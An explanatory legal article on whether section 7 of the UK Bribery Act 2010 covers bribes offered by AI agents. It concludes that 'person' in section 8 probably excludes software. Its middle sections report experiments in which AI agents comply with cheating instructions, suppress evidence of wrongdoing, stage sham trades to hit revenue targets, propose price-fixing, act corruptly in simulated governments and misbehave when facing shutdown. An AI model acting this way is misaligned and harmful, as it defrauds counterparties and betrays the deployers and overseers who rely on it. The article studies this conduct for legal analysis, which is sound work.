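# Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act and bribes paid through AI agents

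## What does section 7 of the Bribery Act punish?

Section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010 makes it a crime, which only businesses can commit, to fail to prevent bribery. A company is guilty when someone who performs services for it bribes another person to win business for the company, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribes. A conviction under section 7 is not a conviction for bribery itself. The Act came into force on 1 July 2011. Section 7 was the first offence of its kind in UK legislation, according to the government's *Bribery Act 2010 guidance*. Parliament has since created similar offences of failing to prevent fraud and the facilitation of tax evasion.

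Lawmakers had human bribers in mind, such as sales staff, local representatives and advisers on commission. An AI agent, which is software that can send messages or make payments with little human input, can now do some of the same work. Whether section 7 applies when software makes the corrupt offer depends on the wording of the offence and of the two bribery offences it relies on.

### The bribes that count

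Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* relies on sections 1 and 6 to define bribery. A bribe can make a company liable under section 7 only if it amounts to an offence under one of those sections.

Section 1 creates the general offence of bribing another person. A person commits it by offering, promising or giving someone "a financial or other advantage", either intending to induce someone to perform a function improperly or to reward them for having done so, or knowing or believing that merely accepting the advantage would be improper. An offer is enough, even if no money changes hands and nobody does anything improper in return. It does not matter whether the briber acts directly or through a third party, or whether the person who gets the advantage is the one whose conduct it is meant to induce or reward. The Law Commission's *Reforming Bribery* (2008), the report that led to the Act, describes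 a businesswoman who gives a friend £10,000 to pass on to one of the friend's colleagues, so that the colleague will send her confidential information about their employer.

Much depends on the meaning of "improperly". The function can be a public one, or any activity connected with a business, a job or an organisation. The person performing it must be expected to act in good faith or impartially, or hold a position of trust, and performance is improper when it breaches that expectation. The test is what a reasonable person in the UK would expect, wherever the events take place. If UK law does not govern the performance, a court must ignore local custom unless the country's written law permits or requires it.

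Section 6, on bribing foreign public officials, instead requires the prosecution to show that the briber intended to influence the official in that official's public role, and intended to obtain or keep business or a business advantage. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone meant the official to act improperly. The Ministry of Justice's *Bribery Act 2010* (2018), a memorandum for the parliamentary committee that reviewed the Act, explains that having to prove this would probably have been a serious obstacle, because prosecutors often struggle to establish what passed between a foreign government and a company seeking its contracts. There is no offence if the written law that applies to the official permits or requires the official to be influenced by the advantage offered. For example, a bidder for a construction contract may offer a community benefit that the tender rules allow.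 Unlike United States law, the Act has no exemption for "facilitation payments", the small sums that people pay officials to carry out routine tasks.

Section 2 covers asking for or taking a bribe, and an offence under it cannot trigger section 7. According to the Ministry, this is because people who take bribes nearly always enrich themselves rather than their employer.

### The elements of section 7

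The offence applies to a "relevant commercial organisation" of any size. That means a company or partnership formed in the UK that carries on business anywhere, or one formed abroad that carries on at least part of its business in the UK. A trade or profession counts as a business. The offence does not apply to an individual trading alone, though sections 1 and 6 still do.

The company must have an associated person, which section 8 defines as a person who performs services for it or on its behalf, in any capacity. An employee, an agent or a subsidiary can qualify, and the law presumes that an employee does unless someone shows otherwise. For everyone else, a court looks at all the circumstances and not just the formal relationship. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on behalf of another. Parliament was not thinking of software in 2010, and a product is not an agent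 in this sense just because the industry now sells it under that name.

The associated person must then bribe someone, which under section 7(3) means that he or she "is, or would be, guilty" of an offence under section 1 or 6. That person need not have been prosecuted, and often could not be, because he or she lives abroad. But according to the *Commentary on Sections* in the Act's official explanatory notes, the prosecution must still show that the person would be guilty if tried. The notes add that the reference to sections 1 and 6 includes people who help or encourage the main offender (by aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring the offence). An associated person who arranges for somebody else to hand over the money can therefore satisfy this element too.

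Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2025), a practitioners' guide, states that the prosecution in a criminal case must generally prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person did the prohibited act and had the state of mind the offence requires. In a section 7 trial, the prosecution must prove both of these about the briber, even though the briber may not be on trial.

The associated person must also intend the bribe to obtain or retain business for the company, or an advantage in the conduct of its business. An employee who bribes a planning officer to approve an extension to her own house has committed a crime, but her employer has not.

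The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone in charge of the company knew about the bribe. If the elements above are present, the company is guilty on the face of it, even if its directors had forbidden the bribe. The Ministry calls this "a form of strict liability". That is a fair description of the company's liability, but it can mislead if applied to the offence as a whole, because the prosecution must still prove all the fault that sections 1 and 6 require of the briber.

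Under section 7(2), a company has a defence if it had adequate procedures designed to prevent its associated persons from bribing. The company, not the prosecution, must prove this, but only on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. The Ministry reasoned that even robust measures cannot stop a representative who is determined to bribe, so a bribe alone cannot settle the matter against the company.

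The Act does not define "adequate", but it requires the Secretary of State to publish guidance. The guidance rests on six principles: proportionality, top-level commitment, risk assessment, due diligence, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. Neither the Act nor the guidance places companies under a general duty to have an anti-bribery programme. Chambers notes that a company without one cannot use the adequate procedures defence if an associated person bribes.

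### Why Parliament created the offence

Companies could be convicted of bribery before 2010, but large ones were hard to convict, even though they had the most opportunities to bribe abroad. Bribery requires a guilty mind, and a company has no mind of its own. Under the identification doctrine, which the courts developed to solve this problem, a company commits such a crime only through a person who is its "directing mind and will". In practice that means directors and a few of the most senior officers. The managing director of a small firm may well pay the bribe personally, but in a multinational the payment is more likely to come from a regional sales office or a local consultant, several levels below anyone whose intentions count as the company's.

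The UK ratified the anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1998, and from 2002 the OECD's monitoring group questioned whether UK law held companies to account.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was at first inclined to leave indirect liability for bribery to a planned general review of corporate crime. Of the 22 respondents who addressed the question, 14 favoured this. The Commission changed its mind because of a May 2008 report by the Woolf Committee on business ethics at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. The committee warned that some advisers who earn large commissions on defence contracts will be tempted to secure a contract with corrupt payments, with or without the company's knowledge, and it urged boards to supervise such risks actively. The Commission concluded that this advice had to be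 backed by a legal duty.

It argued for a new crime partly because companies, together with those who act for them, are in the best position to reduce bribery in overseas trade. It also argued that a company that refuses to bribe should not lose out to rivals who tolerate bribery and face no real prospect of a penalty.

The Commission proposed a narrower offence than the one Parliament passed. The prosecution would have had to prove that someone in the company responsible for preventing bribery had negligently failed to prevent it. The Commission gave the example of a company that hires a local agent in "Blueland", a country where officials are well known to take bribes, and gives the agent no guidance. A company with adequate procedures would have had a defence, unless the negligent person was a director or the equivalent.

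The negligence requirement drew criticism when a parliamentary committee examined the draft Bill, and the government removed it from the version it introduced. The prosecution would have had to prove carelessness under the Commission's scheme, but section 7 instead requires the company to prove that it took adequate care. The company also holds the relevant evidence, including the training records, risk assessments and emails.

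A company can still be guilty of bribery itself, under section 1 or 6, if its directing mind committed the offence. Since the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, it can also be guilty if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within his or her authority. But the government expected section 7 to become the normal charge against companies, because it does not require prosecutors to prove that someone at the top had a guilty mind.

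### Reach, fines and settlements

The territorial reach of section 7 is unusually wide. The bribe can take place anywhere, and only the company, not the briber, needs a connection to the UK. The Ministry of Justice gives an extreme example in which a Philippine national pays a bribe in Sweden, for a Brazilian engineering company, over an infrastructure contract in New Zealand. If the Brazilian company also runs a lift maintenance business in the UK, the bribe falls within section 7, though the Ministry says that whether anyone could prosecute such a case in practice is "an entirely different matter". An AI agent might run on servers in one country, take its instructions from another and email an official in a third. A prosecutor relying on section 7 would not need to decide in which of them the offer took place.

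In England and Wales, a prosecution needs the personal consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service, or of the Director of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles the largest fraud and bribery cases. Section 7 cases are always tried in a higher court, before a jury in England and Wales. The only penalty is an unlimited fine, whereas individuals who commit the underlying bribery face up to ten years in prison. Senior officers who consent to or connive at their company's bribery are personally guilty if the company's offence is under section 1, 2 or 6, but not if it is under section 7.

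To set the fine, courts in England and Wales start from a measure of harm, usually the gross profit from the contract that the bribe won or was meant to win. For section 7 offences, they can instead start from the money the company saved by not putting proper procedures in place. They then adjust the figure for culpability and for aggravating and mitigating factors. A court ordered Glencore, a commodities group, to pay £280 million after its 2022 conviction for bribery offences.

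Many corporate cases end without a conviction because the prosecutor and the company settle through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). The *Crime and Courts Act 2013* introduced DPAs in England and Wales, and prosecutors have been able to use them since February 2014. They are available to companies and other organisations, but not to individuals, and they can cover section 7 offences.

A judge reviews a DPA twice. While the parties are still negotiating, the prosecutor asks the Crown Court, at a private hearing, to declare that an agreement is likely to be in the interests of justice and that the proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Once the parties have settled the terms, the court reviews them again. If the court approves the agreement, it must do so in public and give its reasons. The prosecutor then formally charges the company, and the case is automatically suspended.

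In return, the company accepts conditions, which can include a financial penalty, repayment of profits, compensation for victims, co-operation with investigators and changes to its compliance programme. Any financial penalty must be broadly comparable to the fine the company would have received after pleading guilty. If the company keeps to the terms until the agreement expires, the prosecutor drops the case. If it breaks them, the court can end the agreement, the prosecution can resume, and the statement of facts in the agreement counts as an admission by the company. The Serious Fraud Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements* lists avoiding long and costly trials among the advantages.

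Airbus, the aircraft manufacturer, agreed in 2020 to pay £991 million under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) as the UK share of a €3.6 billion global settlement. Entain, a gambling group, reached a £585 million DPA with the Crown Prosecution Service in 2023. A judge who approves a DPA works from an agreed statement of facts, and no opponent argues that an element of the offence is missing. If a company settled over a bribe paid by software, the hardest legal questions might therefore remain unresolved.

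### AI agents and deployers

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps and can act along the way. The model is typically a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can interpret instructions and write replies. It becomes an agent when it is connected to other systems, such as an email account, a supplier database or a means of payment, and allowed to use them repeatedly without a person's approval each time. A sales manager who asks a chatbot to draft a letter, reads the draft and sends it has made whatever offer the letter contains. But if the manager tells an AI agent to win a customer, the agent may find the purchasing officer, write to her, negotiate and send a gift voucher without anyone seeing the offer before it goes out.

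The deployer is the company that uses an AI agent in its business, whether it built the software or bought it. The deployer would ordinarily be the defendant in a section 7 case, because the bribe is meant to win business for it. The Bribery Act does not use the terms "AI agent" or "deployer".

The statutory language is harder to apply when an AI agent takes the salesperson's place. The first difficulty is that section 8 refers to a "person" who performs services. An AI agent performs services for its deployer in the everyday sense, but a person in law is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties.

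Somebody must also be "guilty of an offence" under section 1 or 6, with the intention, knowledge or belief that those sections require. If an employee told the software to make the corrupt offer, a prosecutor can rely on the employee's state of mind. If no human ordered the bribe, expected it or knew of it, it is hard to say whose guilt the prosecutor would prove. Section 7 is strict towards the company, but that does not remove the need to prove this underlying offence.

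The defence raises a more practical difficulty. It concerns procedures designed to prevent associated persons from bribing, and companies have designed theirs for people, with background checks on consultants, training courses and a telephone line for whistleblowers. A company could have all of these in good order and still give an AI agent a sales target and access to a payment account with no spending limit.

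## How could an AI agent come to pay a bribe?

A hypothetical UK exporter uses an AI agent to sell to customers abroad. The agent finds prospects, negotiates by email and may spend up to £5,000 on each deal without approval. One customer is about to choose between the exporter and a rival. The agent offers the customer's purchasing manager a £4,000 "consulting fee" if the exporter wins the contract, though nobody expects her to do any consulting. The fee is below the spending limit, so the payment system would let it through.

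Such an offer could come about in at least four ways:

- In the instructed case, the exporter's sales director tells the agent to offer the manager money and to call it a consulting fee.
- In the tolerated case, nobody gives that order. The sales director has noticed the agent offering "fees" to other buyers, expects it to happen again, and leaves the agent running because sales are good.
- In the unforeseen case, the exporter told the agent to win contracts and gave it a budget. No human knew or suspected that it would offer a bribe.
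- In the outsourced case, the exporter has hired another firm to find customers, and that firm's AI agent makes the offer on the exporter's behalf.

Who, if anyone, is guilty of the underlying bribery depends heavily on which of these happened.

The exporter's agent needs no unusual technology to pay a bribe. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, points out that an agent with credit card details and access to a hiring platform can pay people as well as persuade them. It is harder to say whether an agent would offer a bribe, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of dishonesty.

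### Dishonest instructions

The instructed case is the easiest to test, because researchers can tell an AI model to cheat and see whether it does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who hand a task to software or to another person. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher rolls than they saw.

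When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and to about 50% when they chose a set of example reports to train it on. When they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% were honest. This last figure is low partly because anyone who moved the dial away from full accuracy counted as cheating, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

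Those experiments used a simple program, not a language model, so the results are about people, who ask for more dishonesty when they do not have to spell it out. This is close to the tolerated case. A sales director who would never type the word "bribe" may be quite comfortable typing "do whatever it takes to close this deal".

Later experiments in the series used language models and ordinary written instructions. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions in the die-roll task asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for more of it from machines than from humans. The machines complied far more often. When the instruction was to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. In a second task, under-reporting income for tax, the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human agents complied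 with only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

A salesperson who receives a corrupt order may refuse it or report it. Judging by these figures, a company loses much of that protection when software receives the order instead. However, the four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The tasks also differ from bribery because a briber has to approach somebody, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that neither task had a social component, such as a chance to collude.

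In one of their supplementary experiments, participants chose an agent, human or machine, after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An exporter could similarly end up selecting for bribery if it hires a sales firm for its AI agent's success rate without asking how the agent wins contracts.

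More recent tests involve more serious misconduct. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) placed AI agents in a fictional company whose chief executive had silenced a whistleblower, and made company profit the agents' main goal. Some of the models suppressed the evidence. Most of those that first wrote out reasoning about fraud and murder clearly acknowledged the ethical dilemma and went ahead anyway. A model that recognises wrongdoing may therefore still take part in it.

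The pressure can also come from employees below the top of the company. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that has to apply procurement rules while employees press it for exceptions. When an employee pleaded urgency, every model's compliance with the rules fell towards zero. With an added "anti-adversarial" mandate, Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the rules every time, but GPT-OSS-120B followed them only 63% of the time under the same pressure, and 45% when breaking the rule carried a small fine. The experiment tested purchasing rules, not side payments, but many companies' limits on gifts and fees are similar.

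### Targets without instructions

When a bribe is unforeseen, nobody has asked the agent to do anything dishonest, so the useful experiments give an agent a business to run and let it choose its methods. The results vary a good deal with the wording of the goal.

In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents run the farms, roasters and retailers of a simulated coffee trade. They saw no misconduct when they told the agents only to maximise net income over 90 days. They then gave the two competing roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, more than any model had earned without a target. In the prompt, they threatened to replace an agent that missed the target and added, "How you achieve the revenue target is fully your decision."

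On the first day GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proposed to its rival that each sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each firm could then book $30,000 of revenue from a pointless swap. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model with the same target, declined all such proposals. But when a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival firm, the two made such trades in all three runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro also agreed to them in all three of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two. With only three runs per pairing, the exact frequencies mean little.

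This was accounting fraud, not bribery, but the agent proposed a corrupt bargain to another business when nobody had suggested one. A similar episode at the exporter would count as tolerated or unforeseen depending on what the person who wrote the target expected. A sham trade cannot go ahead if the other side refuses, whereas offering a bribe can be an offence even if the purchasing manager turns it down.

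Adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost.

Agents in another set of simulations misbehaved without a revenue target or a threat. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. The agents used 13 models across 20 simulations, each covering a year of trading. Their instructions were to operate profitably, and the researchers found nothing in them that encouraged or forbade deception or collusion.

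An AI judge, together with checks against the simulator's records, classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Such emails appeared in every simulation, and false claims were the most common kind. In one collusive email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to align prices at $3.00 for water and $2.50 for standard snacks. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times higher when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times higher when it was replying to a misaligned email. Li and colleagues do not claim that either circumstance caused the behaviour.

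The agents could transfer money to one another, but bribery was not one of the categories. The set-up would also have made bribery hard to find, because a single agent ran each business and a payment to a competitor would have gone to the business itself. The exporter's purchasing manager, by contrast, spends her employer's money and can keep the £4,000 for herself. *CoffeeBench* also has no one in her position.

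Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who also studied simulated vending businesses, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the agents' misconduct "was not an accident". He said they had withheld refunds and colluded on prices deliberately, to maximise profit. According to Li and colleagues, his work draws on the same set of simulations, so it is not fully independent confirmation. "Deliberately" here describes how the software pursued its goal and does not settle whether a criminal court would find intention.

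How often an agent misbehaves seems to depend heavily on the model it uses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios across seven industries, including sales. In each scenario, an agent doing routine tasks came across a threat, such as its own planned shutdown or a loss of data access, and an opportunity to misbehave. Misconduct rates differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Two Gemini models had the highest rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to zero throughout. Bribery was not a separate category here either. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, found a similar spread among older models in games about business dilemmas, such as whether to misreport earnings to a partner, with the share of moral choices ranging from 7.9% to 76.3%.

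Claude models were among the best behaved in some tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the price-fixing email, so a deployer cannot assume that choosing the right brand is enough.

### Simulated corruption and bribes

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested for corruption directly by building simulated governments in which each AI agent played an institution, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. They used three government structures, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which differed in how they concentrated power and oversight. The labels describe simplified templates, not real countries.

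The researchers divided the records of these simulations into 28,112 text segments and had a separate AI model judge each one for corruption. They counted a run as showing "core corruption" if at least one segment contained a sufficiently clear and serious example from any of eight categories. One category was bribery and kickbacks, and the others included embezzlement, fraud, favouritism and conflicts of interest.

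Core corruption occurred in 0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs under the socialist structure, 10% under the communist one and 60% under the federal one. For a small Qwen model, with about four billion parameters, the rate was 100% under all three. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the institution's structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost every time.

The samples are too small for precise estimates. Most combinations of model and structure had ten runs, and those for GPT-5 mini had between eight and twelve. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's 0% extends up to 31%, and the interval for its 60% starts at 26%, so the two overlap. The federal structure also had the most agents, 28 compared with 21 and 23 in the others. One bad segment marks a whole run as corrupt, so if more agents produce more text, a run has more chances to be marked corrupt.

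The AI judge agreed reasonably well with human raters. At least three people rated each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing the judge's answer. The majority agreed with 82% of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge caught 74% of the segments that the majority considered corrupt. Its misses therefore somewhat outnumbered its false alarms.

The paper's main weakness for the exporter is that it never reports bribery separately from the other seven categories. A 60% rate of core corruption could include many bribes or none. In the example of bribery it quotes, black-market fuel syndicates pay off transport officers, who are third parties in the simulated world and not AI agents. The roles are also those of public institutions, where the typical wrong is misuse of official power, whereas section 7 is about the person who pays.

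Only *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games for language models, includes a count of bribe offers. In one game, merchants present bags of goods to a sheriff, who decides whether to inspect them, and a merchant may offer a bribe to get a bag through. Among 1,620 bags, 85% of those that came with a bribe contained contraband, compared with 29% of the rest. The models evidently used bribes where they had something to gain. But the game's rules allow bribes, so offering one is no more dishonest than bluffing at poker. The result is evidence that language models can use bribes sensibly, but it is little evidence of whether they would break a rule against bribery.

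Private deals between agents are less direct evidence, since a private deal is not necessarily corrupt. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports on agents in a game with managers and workers. Among agents running on Gemini, private deals rose from none to 7.2 per 100 agent-rounds when managers received a salary. Agents running on GPT-4o made none in either condition.

### From simulations to real sales agents

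The exporter cannot learn from these experiments how often its agent would offer a bribe. The researchers chose situations in which misconduct could bring an advantage, and left out many of the checks an agent would meet at work, such as a finance department that approves payments or a customer who complains. If one sentence about fraud could stop the sham coffee trades, a deployer that gives its agent sensible instructions might see far less misconduct than these rates suggest. However, models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so Zhang and colleagues let the agents discover the threats and opportunities in their scenarios for themselves.

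Even a very low rate of bribery could matter to a large deployer. An agent that offered a bribe in one negotiation out of 10,000 would offer about ten in 100,000 negotiations. Köbis and colleagues similarly argue that the total volume of dishonesty in general can grow simply because delegation becomes easier and more frequent.

All the misconduct described above took place in experiments, and none of these studies documents an AI agent offering a bribe in real business. However, AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents exceeded their authority outside a simulation.

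Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a human. That could help investigators if a real case arises. The exporter's agent would have made its offer in an email, and if the sales director typed an order to pay the purchasing manager, that order may still be in the system's logs.

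## Can an AI agent be an "associated person"?

A salesman on commission who offered the purchasing manager £4,000 would clearly be an associated person of the exporter. The AI agent did the same work when it found the customer, negotiated with her and made the offer. But section 8 applies to a "person", and the argument about AI agents is mostly about whether that word covers software. No English court appears to have ruled on the question, and no known official guidance treats software as an associated person.

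### The wording of section 8

In section 8(1) of the *Bribery Act 2010*, A is the person who performs the services and C is the company. The later subsections mostly widen the test for whether A is associated with C.

A's capacity is irrelevant under section 8(2), so A could be on the payroll, on a retainer or working unpaid. Section 8(3) lists an employee, an agent and a subsidiary, but the words "for example" show that the list is open. Under section 8(4), whether A is associated depends on all the relevant circumstances, not just the formal relationship. The exporter therefore could not avoid the association by calling its representative an "independent consultant" in the contract if he in fact spent his days selling its products.

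The presumption in section 8(5) applies only to employees, so the prosecution has to prove from the facts that a consultant, subsidiary or anyone else performed services for the organisation.

Section 8(1) also requires the court to disregard "any bribe under consideration" when deciding whether A performs services. Suppose a stranger bribes an official in the hope that the exporter will be grateful. The bribe may have helped the exporter, but it cannot by itself make the stranger an associated person, and he did nothing else for the company. The exporter's regular salesman would still be an associated person if he paid the bribe, because he performs other services for the company.

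The exporter's AI agent would easily meet this part of the test. Even disregarding the £4,000 offer, it finds prospects and negotiates with them all day. If section 8 said "anything that performs services", there would be little doubt that the agent was covered.

### The case for including the agent

The argument for treating an AI agent as an associated person starts with Parliament's instruction that courts look past job titles and contracts to the work A actually does. An AI agent can do a large part of an employee's job.

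Officials have also described software as acting for a business. Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007) reports a VAT dispute in which Customs had ruled that a supplier's software could assess and accept risk on behalf of insurers. That wording is close to the language of section 8. However, Customs was deciding how to tax the supplier's services, so its ruling does not show that software has a legal status of its own.

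The purpose of section 7 strengthens the argument, because Parliament wanted to stop companies from profiting through bribes that their directors knew nothing about. If an AI agent falls outside section 8, an exporter could replace its overseas representatives with software, keep the contracts that the software wins by bribery, and face no section 7 charge as long as no human was involved. A competitor that still employs people would carry the full risk. The Law Commission argued for the offence partly to protect honest companies from this sort of disadvantage.

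Courts can also apply an old statute to new technology. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a 1990 Act that defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation also covered embryos made by a cloning technique that involves no fertilisation. Parliament had not had this technique in mind when it passed the Act. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament had equally little reason to think about software that makes sales when it passed the Bribery Act in 2010.

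A technical reply to the objection that an AI agent has no legal personality, the status of a person in law, is also that a "person" in a statute does not always need separate personality. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, the word includes "a body of persons corporate or unincorporate", unless the contrary intention appears. A members' club or an ordinary English partnership can therefore be a "person", even though it has no legal personality separate from its members. And because the definition uses the word "includes", it does not expressly rule anything out.

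### Why "person" probably excludes the agent

The problem with the functional argument is that section 8 covers services broadly but does not broaden the meaning of "person". Under section 8(2), the capacity in which A acts does not matter, but A must first be a person. The "relevant circumstances" in section 8(4) likewise help a court decide whether A performs services for the company, not whether A is a person.

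The three examples fit this reading. A subsidiary is a company, and an employee is a human with an employment contract. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, and owes the principal duties such as loyalty. An agent can often change the principal's legal position, for instance by making a contract on the principal's behalf. Software cannot legally agree to anything or owe anyone a duty, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense.

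The Interpretation Act also gives little support to the argument for inclusion. It extends "person" to groups such as partnerships and clubs, but their members are people or companies who can each hold rights and duties, and an AI agent has no members. Although the word "includes" leaves the definition open, a court would want some sign that Parliament meant to go further, and the Bribery Act contains none.

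The other sections of the Act support the same conclusion. Section 1 states when "a person" is guilty of bribery, and section 11 provides for prison or a fine for individuals and a fine for "any other person". If an AI agent were a person throughout the Act, a court could in theory convict and fine it, even though it cannot own money. Courts presume that a word keeps the same meaning throughout an Act, which counts against a prosecutor who tries to avoid this absurdity by giving "person" a special meaning in section 8 alone. Section 7 also links the provisions, because it requires that the associated person is or would be guilty of bribery (a separate obstacle for the prosecution).

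*Quintavalle* is a weak precedent for stretching "person" to cover AI agents. The 1990 Act regulated living human embryos, and a cloned embryo was a new kind of living human embryo. Lord Bingham explained the limit by saying that an Act about dogs cannot apply to cats, though it can apply to animals that people did not regard as dogs when Parliament passed it but do now. English law did not regard software as a person in 2010 and still does not.

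### Thaler and the Law Commission

The UK Supreme Court came closest to this question in a patent case, *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Stephen Thaler had applied for two patents and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. According to Law360, he claimed that the machine had devised a food container and a flashing beacon, among other things, on its own. The Comptroller-General, who runs the patent system, treated the applications as withdrawn because Thaler had not named a person as the inventor.

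All five judges sided with the Comptroller-General. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, meaning a human being, and that DABUS "is not a person at all". The Independent's *AI cannot be named as inventor, Supreme Court rules in patent dispute* also quotes him describing DABUS as "a machine with no legal personality".

Only part of this carries over to bribery. The ruling that an inventor must be human does not help in reading section 8, because the Patents Act's requirement also excludes companies, whereas section 8 covers them and gives a subsidiary as an example. The statement that DABUS is not a person of any kind is much more useful, because such a machine cannot be a "person who performs services".

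*Thaler* also bears on the functional argument. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Supreme Court confirms AI cannot be an inventor* (2024) explains that the court asked whether an AI system could be an "inventor" under the Patents Act, and did not question whether DABUS could invent things by itself. Thaler could therefore lose even if the machine had done everything a human inventor does. A prosecutor who proves that the exporter's AI agent did everything a salesman does would face the same difficulty.

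However, the judgment interprets only one statute. *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), a commentary on the intellectual property blog IPwars, shows that Lord Kitchin relied on the structure and content of two sections of the Patents Act, which say who may apply for a patent and require the applicant to identify the inventor. The court had no reason to consider a criminal offence, or an Act whose purpose might be undermined if machines fell outside it. It left policymakers to decide whether the law should recognise AI inventors. A criminal court would have at least as much reason to leave an extension of section 8 to Parliament.

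The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform, states that AI systems "do not currently have separate legal personality", so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The Commission concludes that it is necessary to find a human or an organisation to hold accountable. It warns of "liability gaps", in which no human or organisation is liable for what an AI system did, but adds that a gap is not always a defect, since the law does not make humans liable for every harm they cause either.

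The Commission is more specific about corporate crime. It mentions attributing a human being's guilty mind to a company, and also statutes that make the company liable where "an associated natural person" commits the offence. Read literally, that phrase is too narrow for section 7, because a subsidiary or another company can also be an associated person. The phrase is a summary in a general paper and should not be treated as a considered reading of section 8. But it suggests that the Commission had human wrongdoers in mind when it described offences of this type.

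The paper also gives an example that resembles the unforeseen case. A company lets an AI system write to investors with no human checking the messages, and the system learns that false statements sell more. The Commission considers whether the company or a human being, such as an employee or officer, could be liable. It rules out the system in one sentence, because the system has no legal personality.

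The Commission discusses whether the law should give some AI systems legal personality in future. It points out that legal systems create personality and have granted it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. A lawmaker or court would therefore have to grant personality to an AI agent, which cannot acquire it by performing services or becoming good at sales.

### The Taskforce on liability for another's wrong

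The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the same starting point in a statement on civil claims, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It published the final version on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales.

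The statement covers only private law, which governs claims such as those for breach of contract or negligence, and only harm that nobody intended. CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the draft expressly left out criminal law. The statement does not bind any court, including in a section 7 trial, but judges may well find its reasoning persuasive. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the Taskforce's expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

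Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong committed by an employee even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains why this rule does not make an employer liable for the acts of an AI system. One party can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person who is itself liable for the harm, and an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable. However, if an employee uses the system carelessly and harms someone, the employer can be vicariously liable for the employee's wrong.

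Section 7 makes a company liable for its own failure to prevent bribery, rather than vicariously liable for someone else's crime. But the offence still depends on a wrong by someone else, so the Taskforce's reasoning fits it well. If an AI system cannot commit a wrong, its conduct cannot make the company liable under section 7. A person who misuses the system still can commit a wrong, and that person's employer may still be liable.

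A prosecutor might prefer the part of the statement on "non-delegable" duties. Whoever owes such a duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, remains responsible even after handing the work to someone else. The Taskforce concludes that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm the duty was meant to prevent, even if using the system was not careless. It does not matter there that the AI is not a person. The prosecutor could argue that it should not matter in a bribery case either, since section 7 also punishes a company for its own failure.

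A hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, so a claim depends on whether the patient received safe treatment. Parliament made the section 7 offence depend on "a person" associated with the company bribing someone. It did not place companies under a general duty to ensure that no corrupt offer goes out in their name. A court would have to remove the requirement of an associated person to treat section 7 as a non-delegable duty.

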